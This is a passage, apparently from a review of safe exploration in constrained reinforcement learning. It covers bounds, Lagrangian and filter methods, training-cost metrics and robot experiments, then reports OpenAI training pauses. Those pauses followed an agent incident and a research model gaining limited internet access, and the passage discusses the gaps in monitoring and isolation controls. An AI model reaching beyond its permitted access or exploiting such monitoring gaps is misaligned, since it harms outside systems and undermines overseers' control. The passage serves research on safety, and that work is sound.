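Lower bounds justify the step from the first row to the second, but no comparable result justifies the factor of 10,000 between the second and the third. That factor equals S² and comes almost entirely from the fixed part of DOPE+'s regret, so better algorithms or proofs may remove much of it.

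### Exploring safely without a reward

The title of *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) appears to contradict these results. In reward-free reinforcement learning, the learner first explores without receiving any reward. Somebody then specifies a reward function, and the learner computes a near-optimal policy for it from the data already collected. This suits tasks such as driving, where designers may want to try many reward functions without sending the car out again for each one.

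Huang and colleagues add a constraint to the exploration phase. They give the learner the cost of each action in each state, a strictly safe baseline and a lower limit on its margin d, but not the transition probabilities. Their method, SWEET, plays the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost is clearly below the threshold, much as OptPess-LP does. Then, from the policies whose pessimistic cost is acceptable, it repeatedly chooses the one whose outcome it can predict least accurately. It stops when it can predict even that policy's outcome accurately enough.

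The learner must also gather enough information about policies it was never allowed to play on their own, which it does by playing mixtures of these policies with the baseline. Suppose a policy can run safely with a weight of 1/20, with the baseline taking the rest, and the uncertainty about this mixture is at most 0.001. Under SWEET's measure of uncertainty, the uncertainty about the policy itself is then at most 20 times as large, or 0.02. A smaller margin permits a smaller weight, so the learner has to estimate the mixtures more accurately.

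For problems with a separate record for each state, the number of exploration episodes is of order

(HS²A/ρ²) · (1/ε² + 1/d²)

if only exploration has to be safe. Costs and rewards are scaled here so that neither can exceed 1 in an episode. Without a constraint, the best known method needs about HS²A/ε². The claim of "nearly no additional" samples is therefore correct about H, S, A and small ε, but it treats the margins as constants. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.10, the difference is large:

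| Permitted error ε | Episodes without a constraint, divided by HS²A | Episodes with safe exploration, divided by HS²A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.01 million | 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2 million | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 101 million | 101 |

When both margins are 0.5, the ratio is only about 4 for all three values of ε. If the final policy must also satisfy a constraint chosen after exploration, requiring strict feasibility again adds a factor, and the term 1/ε² becomes 1/(ε²ρ′²), where ρ′ is the smallest Slater margin that any such constraint may have.

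The result is compatible with the lower bound of Zuo and Stradi, partly because the two bounds measure different things. Their bound is on regret, the reward lost while learning, and a reward-free learner has no reward to lose during exploration. The bound for SWEET is on the number of episodes, and an episode that runs the baseline policy counts the same as any other. The two measures agree where they can be compared, since regret of √K/ρ corresponds to an average loss of ε after 1/(ε²ρ²) episodes, which is also the ε-dependent part of the bound for SWEET.

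A learner that has to be ready for any reward function must learn about the whole environment, and the known methods need on the order of S²A episodes for that even without a safety constraint. Exploring safely adds relatively few episodes to that number. By contrast, a learner with one known reward could, without the constraint, concentrate on the few policies that might be best.

Some dependence on d is probably unavoidable in reward-free exploration too. The pair of environments with swapped costs can be rebuilt with known costs by letting each action lead to a costly state with an unknown probability. A safe learner could again try the two informative actions only rarely, so the number of episodes would grow as d shrank. The swapped costs suggest growth of only 1/(dρ), so the number may not have to grow as fast as the 1/(ρ²d²) in the bound for SWEET.

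The margin matters more when the learner can't keep a record for every state. Huang and colleagues give a second version of SWEET for low-rank problems, where a small number of features determines the transitions but the learner has to discover those features. To collect varied enough data, this version sometimes takes random actions at two steps of an episode, with probability d/6 at each. A smaller margin means fewer random actions, and the part of the bound that depends on ε contains 1/d² as well as 1/ρ². With d = 0.01, the 1/d² term multiplies that part by 10,000, however small ε is.

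## Do deep reinforcement learning methods stay safe while they train?

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead of the per-state counts and averages of a tabular learner, so it can handle camera images and continuous movements. One network usually computes the policy, and others, called critics, estimate future reward and cost. Most of these methods aim for a safe policy at the end of training but break the safety constraint along the way. The few that have stayed safe in experiments started with an already safe policy, or with data or a model good enough to find one.

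### Why the proofs do not carry over

The safety proofs for OptPess-LP and DOPE need confidence intervals that contain the true values with a known probability. A tabular learner gives a very wide interval to an action it has never tried. A neural network produces an estimate for any input, even one unlike its training data, with no guaranteed margin of error. Researchers often train an ensemble, a group of networks with different random starting weights, and use the spread of their predictions to estimate uncertainty. Suppose five networks have learned the delivery robot's braking distance from data on dry roads. On ice, all five may still predict the dry-road distance, so the spread would be small even though the predicted distance is dangerously short.

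The proofs also assume an exact policy update. OptPess-LP solves a linear program, so the pessimistic cost of its next policy is at most τ. A deep learner instead adjusts its network's weights in a direction estimated from a batch of runs. The same weights control the robot everywhere, so a change that makes it safer on one street may make it less safe on another. The batch can also underestimate how often the policy collides. If a policy collides in 30% of runs and the limit is 20%, a batch of 20 runs contains four collisions or fewer about 24% of the time, and the learner then treats the policy as safe.

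### Lagrangian methods

The simplest deep methods for constrained problems add a penalty on cost to an existing algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects a batch of runs, makes the more successful actions more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO-Lagrangian maximises reward minus λ times cost. After each batch, it changes the weight λ in proportion to Ĉ − τ, where Ĉ is the average cost in the batch and τ is the threshold. Under this rule, the policy's cost can swing around the threshold even when every cost is known exactly. The method is meant to balance reward and cost by the end of training, and it places no limit on the cost of the policies before that.

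Early policies are often the least safe because the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) usually starts near zero. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) tested a similar method, TRPO-Lagrangian, with an initial weight of 0.001, a step size of 0.005 and ten episodes per update in its simplest tasks. At these settings, a delivery robot that always drove fast would exceed its limit by 0.20 and raise the weight by only 0.001 per batch. The weight would take about 2,000 batches, or 20,000 episodes, to reach 2, where cautious driving becomes equally attractive. By then the robot's positive violation would total about 4,000. The weight rises faster in tasks with larger costs, but only after the measured cost has exceeded the limit.

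In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed setting the price with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and the trend:

λ = max{0, K_P · (Ĉ − τ) + K_I · I + K_D · max{0, Ĉ − Ĉ_previous}}

Here I is the accumulated excess, which never drops below zero, and the three K's are constants that the user sets. The ordinary rule uses only the accumulated excess. Suppose the robot's measured cost rises from 0.10 to 0.18 between two batches, with K_P = 10, K_D = 20 and I = 0. The first term is −0.2 and the last is 1.6, so the Lagrange multiplier rises to 1.4 while the robot is still below its threshold of 0.20. The ordinary rule would leave it at zero. The controller can therefore reduce overshoot, but it has no guaranteed bound on violation, and it needs data from the current policy before it can set the multiplier.

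### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits the cost of each new policy. At every update, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward, subject to two limits. The policy's estimated cost must be at most τ, and its average distance from the current policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, must be at most κ. The second limit defines a trust region around the current policy.

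The estimate comes from runs of the current policy and assumes that the new policy will visit the same states equally often. This is only approximately true, and the approximation gets worse as the policies move apart. Achiam and colleagues prove that the resulting excess is limited:

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ τ + √(2κ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)²

In this formula, γ is the discount factor, C is the discounted expected cost, and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected future cost in any single state.

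The bound is loose at ordinary settings. Eckel and colleagues ran CPO with κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, for which the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. With ε = 0.1, limiting the excess to 1 would require a κ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make training extremely slow.

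The bound also applies only if some policy in the trust region meets the estimated constraint. A randomly initialised network may start with a cost far above the threshold. CPO then takes a recovery step, which lowers cost and ignores reward, and the theorem does not cover the episodes before the policy becomes safe. Even after that, the implementation departs from the theorem by using a linear approximation of the cost and a quadratic approximation of the trust region, both estimated from samples.

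These departures matter in experiments. In the original tests on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, CPO failed to meet the cost limit on most tasks, while Lagrangian methods usually met it by the end of training. Eckel and colleagues later trained CPO on four levels of a small navigation task with a cost limit of 5. The final policies exceeded the limit on three levels, with average costs of 19.58, 6.98, 4.94 and 8.28. These averages come from only three training runs with different random seeds.

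### Safety filters and shields

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the robot chooses from a short list of actions, the filter can block the unsafe ones, and researchers then often call it a shield. The protection starts with the untrained network's first action and continues after training. It depends only on the filter's description of which actions are safe, not on what the policy has learned.

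For continuous actions such as speed and steering, the most common filter is closest-point projection. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write it as

Φ(s, a) = the action ã that minimises ½‖ã − a‖², subject to g(s, ã) ≤ 0

where a is the action that the policy proposes in state s, and g(s, ã) ≤ 0 describes the safe actions. An action counts as safe only if some way of continuing satisfies the constraint at every later step. This excludes traps, such as driving onto an icy ramp.

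Suppose the robot is half a metre from an obstacle and can brake at 4 m/s². It can stop in time from any speed up to √(2 × 4 × 0.5) = 2 m/s. If the policy proposes 5 m/s with a slight left turn, the filter reduces the speed to 2 m/s and leaves the turn alone. But if the road is wet and the robot can brake at only 2 m/s², the filter's model is wrong, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s. A filter designed for wet roads would limit the speed to 1.4 m/s in all weather, which is safe but often slower than necessary.

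Markgraf and colleagues assume that the set of safe actions is convex, which means that any blend of two safe actions is also safe. This assumption fails if the robot can safely pass a parked van on the left or the right but can't drive straight ahead. The designer then has to describe a smaller, convex set, for example by allowing only the left side. Markgraf and colleagues consider the assumption mild because designers usually simplify safe sets this way already.

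Projection also removes information that the policy needs in order to learn. The filter turns proposals of 3 m/s and 5 m/s into the same 2 m/s, so both earn the same reward, and the learner can't tell that 3 is closer to a safe speed. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Its effect depends on where the designer puts the filter:

- If the filter is part of the environment, the critic has to discover from data that all speeds above 2 m/s lead to the same result. It learns this only approximately.
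- If the filter is the last layer of the policy network, training passes gradients through it. A gradient tells the learner how a small change in its output would affect the result. Above 2 m/s, a small change in the proposed speed has no effect, so the gradient for speed is exactly zero and the network gets no signal to slow down.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If the filter reduces speeds to 2 m/s and the penalty is 0.1 per m/s, a proposal of 5 m/s loses 0.3 and one of 3 m/s loses 0.1, so the learner again has a reason to propose lower speeds. Markgraf and colleagues found experimentally that aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside the policy, but with suitable penalties that design matched or outperformed the other across a range of environments.

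Without a penalty, the policy may keep outputting 5 m/s, since the filter always corrects it. The user must then keep the filter running after training, because the network hasn't learned to act safely without it.

### Adding up the cost of training

A learning curve shows the average cost of each batch during training, and readers tend to look at where it ends. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, as in the original Safety Gym tests, and a learner averages a cost of 60 in its first 2,000 episodes and 15 in the remaining 8,000. Its curve ends well below the limit, but the early episodes have a total cost of 120,000 and a positive violation of 2,000 × (60 − 25) = 70,000.

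Safety Gym's creators therefore also reported the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. This counts early harm, but it allows safe episodes to offset unsafe ones. In the terms used for CMDPs, the cost rate is

(τ + signed violation/K)/H

In the example, the total cost is 240,000 over 10 million steps, so the cost rate is 0.024. A learner that stayed exactly at the limit in every episode would never break the constraint, but its rate would be 0.025. By this measure, the learner with 2,000 unsafe episodes looks slightly safer.

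Even so, the cost rate can reveal things that the final cost does not. Eckel and colleagues' navigation task, Circle2D, rewards an agent for approaching the centre of a circle and charges it for entering a forbidden zone around the centre. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, and training lasts a million. Results on the hardest level were as follows:

| Algorithm | Cost rate during training | Final cost per episode (limit 5) |
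|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 9.00 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.19 | 6.29 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 8.28 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0 |

SAC-LB uses a log barrier, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes. Both ended with almost no cost, while CPO ended above the limit, yet all three accumulated about 110,000 units of cost during training, so the final cost did not show how much each method had accumulated. If every episode lasted 50 steps, that total averages 5.5 per episode, above the limit of 5.

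Averages over seeds can also hide violations. On the third of the four levels, WCSAC's final cost averaged 3.49 over three seeds, but Eckel and colleagues explain that some runs ended with a cost of 0 and others ignored the forbidden zone. The three costs add up to about 10.5 and at least one is 0, so at least one run must have ended above the limit.

### Consecutive unsafe steps

The cost rate treats ten brief entries into a forbidden zone the same as one long stay. Eckel and colleagues argue that long stays are more harmful and also less informative, because a learner finds out more about the boundary by touching it briefly. Their measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), works as follows:

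1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken series of steps with a cost, and divide its length by the length of the episode.
2. For each rollout, which may contain several episodes, keep the largest of these values.
3. Divide training into three equal parts and, in each part, average the highest 10% of the values from step 2.

On the second level of Circle2D, SAC-Lagrangian had longer unsafe stretches during training than TRPO-Lagrangian but ended with a safer policy. SAC-Lagrangian scored 0.62, 0.63 and 0.43 in the three parts of training, where 0.62 means 31 costly steps in a row in a 50-step episode. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.46, 0.22 and 0.22. Its final cost was 9.39, which is above the limit, while SAC-Lagrangian's was 3.32.

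The scores are not entirely comparable across algorithms. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected ten episodes per update, and the others collected one. If a rollout is the data for one update, step 2 takes the largest of ten values for the first two and a single value for the rest, which raises the scores of the first two. That would make the contrast on the second level stronger, since TRPO-Lagrangian scored lower there despite this disadvantage.

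Eckel and colleagues also report that EMCC falls during training for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, meaning that these methods explore most dangerously early on. Their figures for the easiest level do not fit this pattern, since EMCC fell from 0.68 to 0.54 and then rose to 0.69 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and rose from 0.56 to 0.63 for CPO. EMCC also leaves out how often long stays happen outside the worst 10% of rollouts, so it can supplement the total cost but not replace it.

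### What "zero violation" can mean in a title

In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) use "zero-constraint-violation" to describe the policy after training converges. They say they cannot guarantee zero violations during training, and they report a few early on. Under the definitions used for CMDPs, this is a result about the final policy.

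The paper addresses a real weakness of Lagrangian methods. If the cost signal is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, a learner that has stopped colliding receives no further information about danger and may drift back towards it. Ma and colleagues replace this signal with a safety index that rises before a collision:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k · ḋ

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance, ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, and σ, n and k are constants. Take σ = 0, n = 1, k = 1 and a minimum distance of 1 metre. A robot that is 3 metres away and approaching at 2.5 m/s has an index of 1 − 3 + 2.5 = 0.5. The positive value marks the situation as dangerous while the robot still has room to brake.

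The learner tries to ensure that the index falls whenever it is positive and stays at or below zero otherwise. It learns from data how each action changes the index, so it needs no model of the robot's movements. But the index itself requires prior knowledge that distance and approach speed determine the danger. The learner enforces the condition on the index with a Lagrangian that has a separate multiplier for each state. Actions can violate the condition while the network and the multipliers are still changing.

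Ma and colleagues compared their algorithm, SSAC, with CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on four Safety Gym tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of zero. SSAC's cost rate fell towards zero, while the others' stayed positive. A falling cost rate doesn't rule out early harm, because if all the violations come early, their total stays fixed while the number of steps grows, and the rate approaches zero. SSAC also earned less reward than some of the other algorithms, whose agents drove straight across the hazards.

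The same paper includes an experiment with the controller of a real autonomous vehicle. The policy learned entirely in a traffic simulator, and the controller then ran the finished policy in simulated traffic, so no vehicle drove on a road. Late in training, about 0.5% of steps still had a cost, which Ma and colleagues attribute to simulated cars that hit the learner's car after it had stopped.

### A race car with a policy to fall back on

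Experiments published in 2026 provide better evidence about safety during training, partly because two of them used a physical robot. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which needs a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. This prior policy plays the same role as the baseline in S-OPS, but SOOPER can switch policies in the middle of an episode, whereas S-OPS chooses between the baseline and a new policy before the episode starts.

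SOOPER learns a world model, a neural network ensemble that predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in this run to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the robot takes the proposed action now and follows the prior policy afterwards. If the sum is below the limit, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over.

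Suppose the limit is 25. If the robot has a cost of 12 so far and the pessimistic estimate for the rest is 9, the sum is 21 and the robot continues. Later, with a cost of 18 and an estimate of 8, the sum is 26 and the robot switches to the prior policy. This works because the robot takes a new action only after confirming that it can follow the prior policy from the next step on without exceeding the limit.

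SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by adding to each step's predicted cost a penalty proportional to the ensemble's uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the movements are a smooth function of state and action with Gaussian noise, that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct, and that the prior policy is safe. It also requires that, from any state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. Nobody has shown that a neural network ensemble meets the condition on uncertainty, so the theorem explains the design of the version that runs on robots but does not guarantee that this version stays within the cost limit.

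The new policy practises inside the world model, where a collision harms nobody. A practice run ends whenever SOOPER would have handed control to the prior policy, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from there. This solves a problem similar to action aliasing. In a version without these early endings, the learner got no signal that it had triggered the prior policy, and its costs stayed high in two simulated tasks.

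Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the real dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy. They compared it with SAILR, another method with a backup policy, and with CRPO and a primal-dual method, neither of which guarantees safety during learning. All four started from the same prior policy. They used five seeds and recorded the largest average cost at any point in training, estimating each average from 128 runs. This measure is stricter than the cost rate because a safe batch cannot offset an unsafe one. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. It also stayed safe in a task where its only observations were greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels.

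The prior policy also helped the agent learn the task. In a navigation task where the goal was half its usual size, versions that learned the new policy from scratch, with the prior policy or a braking rule only as a backup, failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. A version that started from the prior policy, with only a braking rule as a backup, was safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

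The physical test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. In a second test, the researchers trained the prior policy on 25,000 recorded transitions, or roughly ten minutes of real driving, and the average cost again stayed within the limit.

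### Testing each policy in several models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, a method that uses no fallback during a run. SBSRL draws M plausible models of the robot's movements and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is at most τ − Δ in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to reality, the allowance Δ covers the remaining difference, and the policy is safe on the real robot. To make the robot explore, SBSRL also requires each policy to visit states and actions the learner is uncertain about, as long as some safe policy can do so.

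The safety proof applies when the models come from a Gaussian process, the type of statistical model that SafeMDP uses. It needs enough samples to make a close one likely:

M ≥ log δ/log(1 − exp(−D · (B²/2 + φ)))

Here D is the number of quantities that describe the state, B limits how far reality may differ from the learner's initial model, and φ is now a number that grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. If, for illustration, B²/2 + φ is 2, then with D = 7, as for the race car, and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 3.6 million models.

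In their Gaussian process experiments, Vignola and colleagues used 30. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode over five seeds on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A comparison method that checked policies only against the average prediction broke the constraint in both tasks. SBSRL started with recorded data in the cart task but not in the pendulum task. The main experiments used a fast sampling method that the theory does not cover. The researchers also tried two other methods, one of which caused small violations in the cart task. The reported mean and standard deviation match a violation in exactly one of the five seeds.

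On the race car, SBSRL used an ensemble of five neural networks. Vignola and colleagues say that this version "does not inherit the GP theorems", so the experiment is the only evidence of its safety.

| Test on the physical car | What the learner started with | Seeds | Result during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | policy from a physics simulator | 5 | average cost within the limit |
| SOOPER | policy from 25,000 recorded transitions | 5 | average cost within the limit |
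| SBSRL | recorded real drives | 3 | average cost within the limit |
| SBSRL, checking only the average cost estimate | recorded real drives | 3 | higher cost than full SBSRL |

The three successful tests are encouraging, but they are not independent. Both papers come from ETH Zurich, share several researchers and use the same car set-up. They also report averages over seeds, so a violation in a single run might not show, as happened with WCSAC. Even if no run violated the constraint, the true violation rate per training run could still be as high as 63% given three runs, or 45% given five, at 95% confidence.

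In the SBSRL test, the cost is the kinetic energy that the car loses in collisions, so the car can touch a tyre and still stay within any limit above zero. The total covers only online learning, so it leaves out any collisions that happened while people collected the recorded drives.

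## When is a safe final policy enough?

A safe final policy is enough when all the learning takes place in a simulator and only the finished policy drives a robot on real streets. Crashing a simulated robot harms nobody, so a guarantee for the final policy protects everyone the real robot could hit. Requiring safety during learning as well would take extra episodes and reduce reward without any benefit. The same goes for a learner that works only from recorded data, because it runs no policies while learning.

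Free exploration can also lead to a better safe policy. On the street where every position has a cost of 0.18, a learner that enters only positions it can already certify as safe gets stuck before reaching the district at the far end. A learner that explores freely in a simulator can drive down the whole street, find that every position's cost is below the limit of 0.20, and return a policy that safely reaches the district.

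This argument assumes that the simulator is accurate, that no learning has to happen on the real system, and that learning stops before release.

### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose a fast run has an expected cost of 0.40 in the simulator but 0.55 on the delivery robot's actual streets. The learner returns the coin policy, which drives fast a third of the time and has a simulated cost of 0.20, exactly the limit. Its real cost is 0.25, so it violates the constraint in every episode after release. Constrained problems are especially sensitive to such errors because the best policy often uses the whole cost allowance, leaving no margin for error.

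In longer tasks, small errors add up. Suppose each step costs at most 1, and the simulated and real probabilities of any event at the next step differ by at most e. An error at step h can then change the expected cost of the remaining H − h steps by at most e · (H − h). Over a whole episode, the simulated and real costs of a policy can differ by up to

e · H(H − 1)/2

With 20 steps and an error of one in a thousand, that is 0.19. A user who knows e can train against a threshold lowered by this amount. If the robot's user lowers the simulated threshold to 0.15, for example, the learner drives fast in a sixth of episodes. The real cost is then 0.175, which is safe, and the expected reward is 0.40, compared with 0.43 for the best policy that is safe on the real streets. But the user needs real data to find out how wrong the simulator is.

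The user could test the finished policy on real streets before relying on it. Detecting a real cost of 0.25 would take about 600 runs, the same as for an unsafe baseline. If the cost counts collisions, those runs would include about 150 collisions, 30 more than the threshold allows. The test itself can therefore cause harm, which a guarantee that holds only in the simulator doesn't cover.

The tests that developers run on language models before release can also miss failures that appear in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model. This is one company's account of one model, so it doesn't establish how often such tests miss failures.

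### When learning has to happen on the real system

A safe final policy is not enough when a single violation during training can cause permanent harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm with a limit on the torque in its joints. Exceeding the limit once can damage the hardware beyond repair, so a learner that trains on the arm itself has to stay within the limit from the first step.

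Medicine has the same problem, with higher stakes. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a learner that chooses drug doses and ventilator settings, with a cap on the dose and a limit on the probability of death. A simulator can't predict how a particular patient will respond, even if it represents the average patient well. The first doses are therefore both treatment and experiment, and a mistake can harm the patient.

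Learning on real hardware can be safe. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a 2012 demonstration by Gillula and Tomlin of guaranteed safe online learning on a quadrotor drone that had to stay within altitude limits. A safety filter can provide such a guarantee by taking over while the drone can still stop below the upper limit. Like the delivery robot's speed filter, it needs a correct model of braking, which for a drone has to allow for the worst gust of wind. The race car experiments also relied on knowledge gathered before online learning began.

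A user can also combine the two approaches by exploring freely in a simulator and then learning safely on the real system. Suppose the robot uses its simulator-trained policy, with a real cost of 0.175, as the baseline for S-OPS. This baseline has an expected reward of 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the cautious policy, but its margin is only 0.025. At first, the robot can try fast driving in only one in 33 episodes, compared with one in nine from the cautious baseline. Its initial expected reward is still higher, at about 0.42 compared with 0.37. But the user has to measure the baseline's cost on real streets first, because S-OPS isn't safe if the figure it uses is below the true cost.

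### When learning never ends

A system that keeps learning after release has no final policy. Suppose the robot's owner retrains it on new data and releases the result every week. Each retraining produces a "final" policy, so customers encounter 52 of them in a year. If each one has a 5% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance that all 52 are safe is about 7%. To keep the total risk for the year at 5%, each release can have at most about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. This is the zero-violation requirement applied to weekly releases instead of episodes.

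OpenAI's long-running model went through such a cycle. After pausing employees' access to the first version, OpenAI used that version's failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. It also began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access.

Stopping learning at release doesn't solve the problem either, because the world can change around a fixed policy. If busier streets raise the expected cost of a fast run from 0.40 to 0.50, the cost of the coin policy rises from 0.20 to 0.23. The policy was safe when the owner tested it but is now unsafe. The owner therefore has to keep measuring its cost, and any correction starts another round of learning.

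### An argument about more capable systems

In *Exploring safe exploration*, a 2020 post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, Evan Hubinger considered whether research on avoiding accidents during training is relevant to AI systems much more capable than today's. He distinguished two kinds of exploration. Within an episode, a policy may explore because doing so earns more reward in that same episode, as when a robot looks down two streets before choosing one. Exploration across episodes means trying something to collect data that will help in later episodes, even if it lowers the reward in the current one.

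Ordinary training automatically encourages exploration within an episode, but designers have to add exploration across episodes deliberately. Hubinger argued that research on safe exploration is best understood as an attempt to make exploration across episodes less harmful. He thought the problem mattered most in online learning, where a learner might crash a real car to get more data about crashes.

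He was arguing against a definition of safe exploration as avoiding "an accidental mistake". If an accident is anything the engineers didn't intend, the term covers most of AI safety. If it is something the AI system itself didn't intend, avoiding accidents is a matter of competence, and a system with the wrong goal could become very good at avoiding them and still do harm.

Rohin Shah, whose earlier comment had prompted the post, replied that he had only been describing how machine-learning researchers use the term. He agreed that the definition makes no sense for powerful AI systems, because it depends on the viewpoint of an engineer outside the system. But he thought it made a lot of sense for current systems, such as a self-driving car that has to learn without a single collision. Engineers can use what they know about driving to guide the car's training.

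CMDP methods need an engineer of this kind to assign a cost to each harmful action, choose the threshold, and often supply a safe baseline. This is feasible for collisions, but much harder for an agent that can write and run its own programs, since nobody can list everything it might damage. In the discussion, Hubinger said he would generally count the constraints as part of the objective, so constrained learning is partly a way of specifying what people want. If the cost leaves out an important harm, a learner can satisfy its constraint in every episode and still cause that harm.

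Low regret implies safety only if the reward includes the harm from a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would then dominate the total regret. When harm counts only as a separate cost, a reckless learner can have very low regret.

Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, predicted with low confidence that episode boundaries would probably become obsolete, since people learn without them. If he is right, the guarantees can no longer rely on counting violations per episode or on returning to a safe starting point. He also expected no sharp line between accidents and acceptable behaviour. For example, a robot arm may crash into a table, or merely move in a way that wears the arm out sooner. CMDPs can represent this difference by assigning the two outcomes different costs.

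### Training with live tools

A language model being trained as an agent with reinforcement learning attempts tasks such as fixing software, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. During an attempt, the model may run code or use other tools. If those tools can reach the internet, a training episode can affect other people's computers, and the simulator argument no longer applies.

This risk led OpenAI to interrupt its training in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) attributes the interruption to a July incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned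 run was still on hold. It now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, not only at the end.

OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation and monitoring for runs that use tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers.

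In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to extend safety cases to training, but it calls full ones an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its proposal therefore doesn't require a full safety case before a run continues.

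OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also call for several senior managers to review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had used teams of its own agents to test the new defences and had fixed the flaws they found. Later that month, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified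 the fixes.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also delayed some training, but for a different stated reason. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that he had put off pretraining the company's latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text and takes no actions in the outside world, so the delay mainly gives the company time to prepare for later stages.

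OpenAI's leaders have since proposed requiring all companies in the industry to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, points out that the proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

None of these measures provides a CMDP guarantee. They set no threshold on expected cost, and no theorem bounds the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. A safety case may contain strong evidence, but people have to judge whether it is strong enough. Monitoring can shorten a violation but not prevent it, because it detects harmful activity after it has started. Under OpenAI's targets, up to an hour may pass between detection and a pause.

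Barring internet access, by contrast, is meant to make the simulator argument valid again. If nothing can leave the training environment, mistakes inside it harm nobody outside. But the training environment then differs from the one in which people will use the model, and an agent that has never used the live internet may behave differently when it first gets access. Stricter isolation therefore makes careful testing at release more important.

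### Which promise to ask for

A safe final policy is enough if training cannot harm anyone or anything that matters, and the user stops updating the policy before release. The guarantee must cover the policy the user will run, whether that is the mixture or the last iterate. The user also needs a margin for differences between training and the real world, and should introduce the policy gradually while measuring its real cost.

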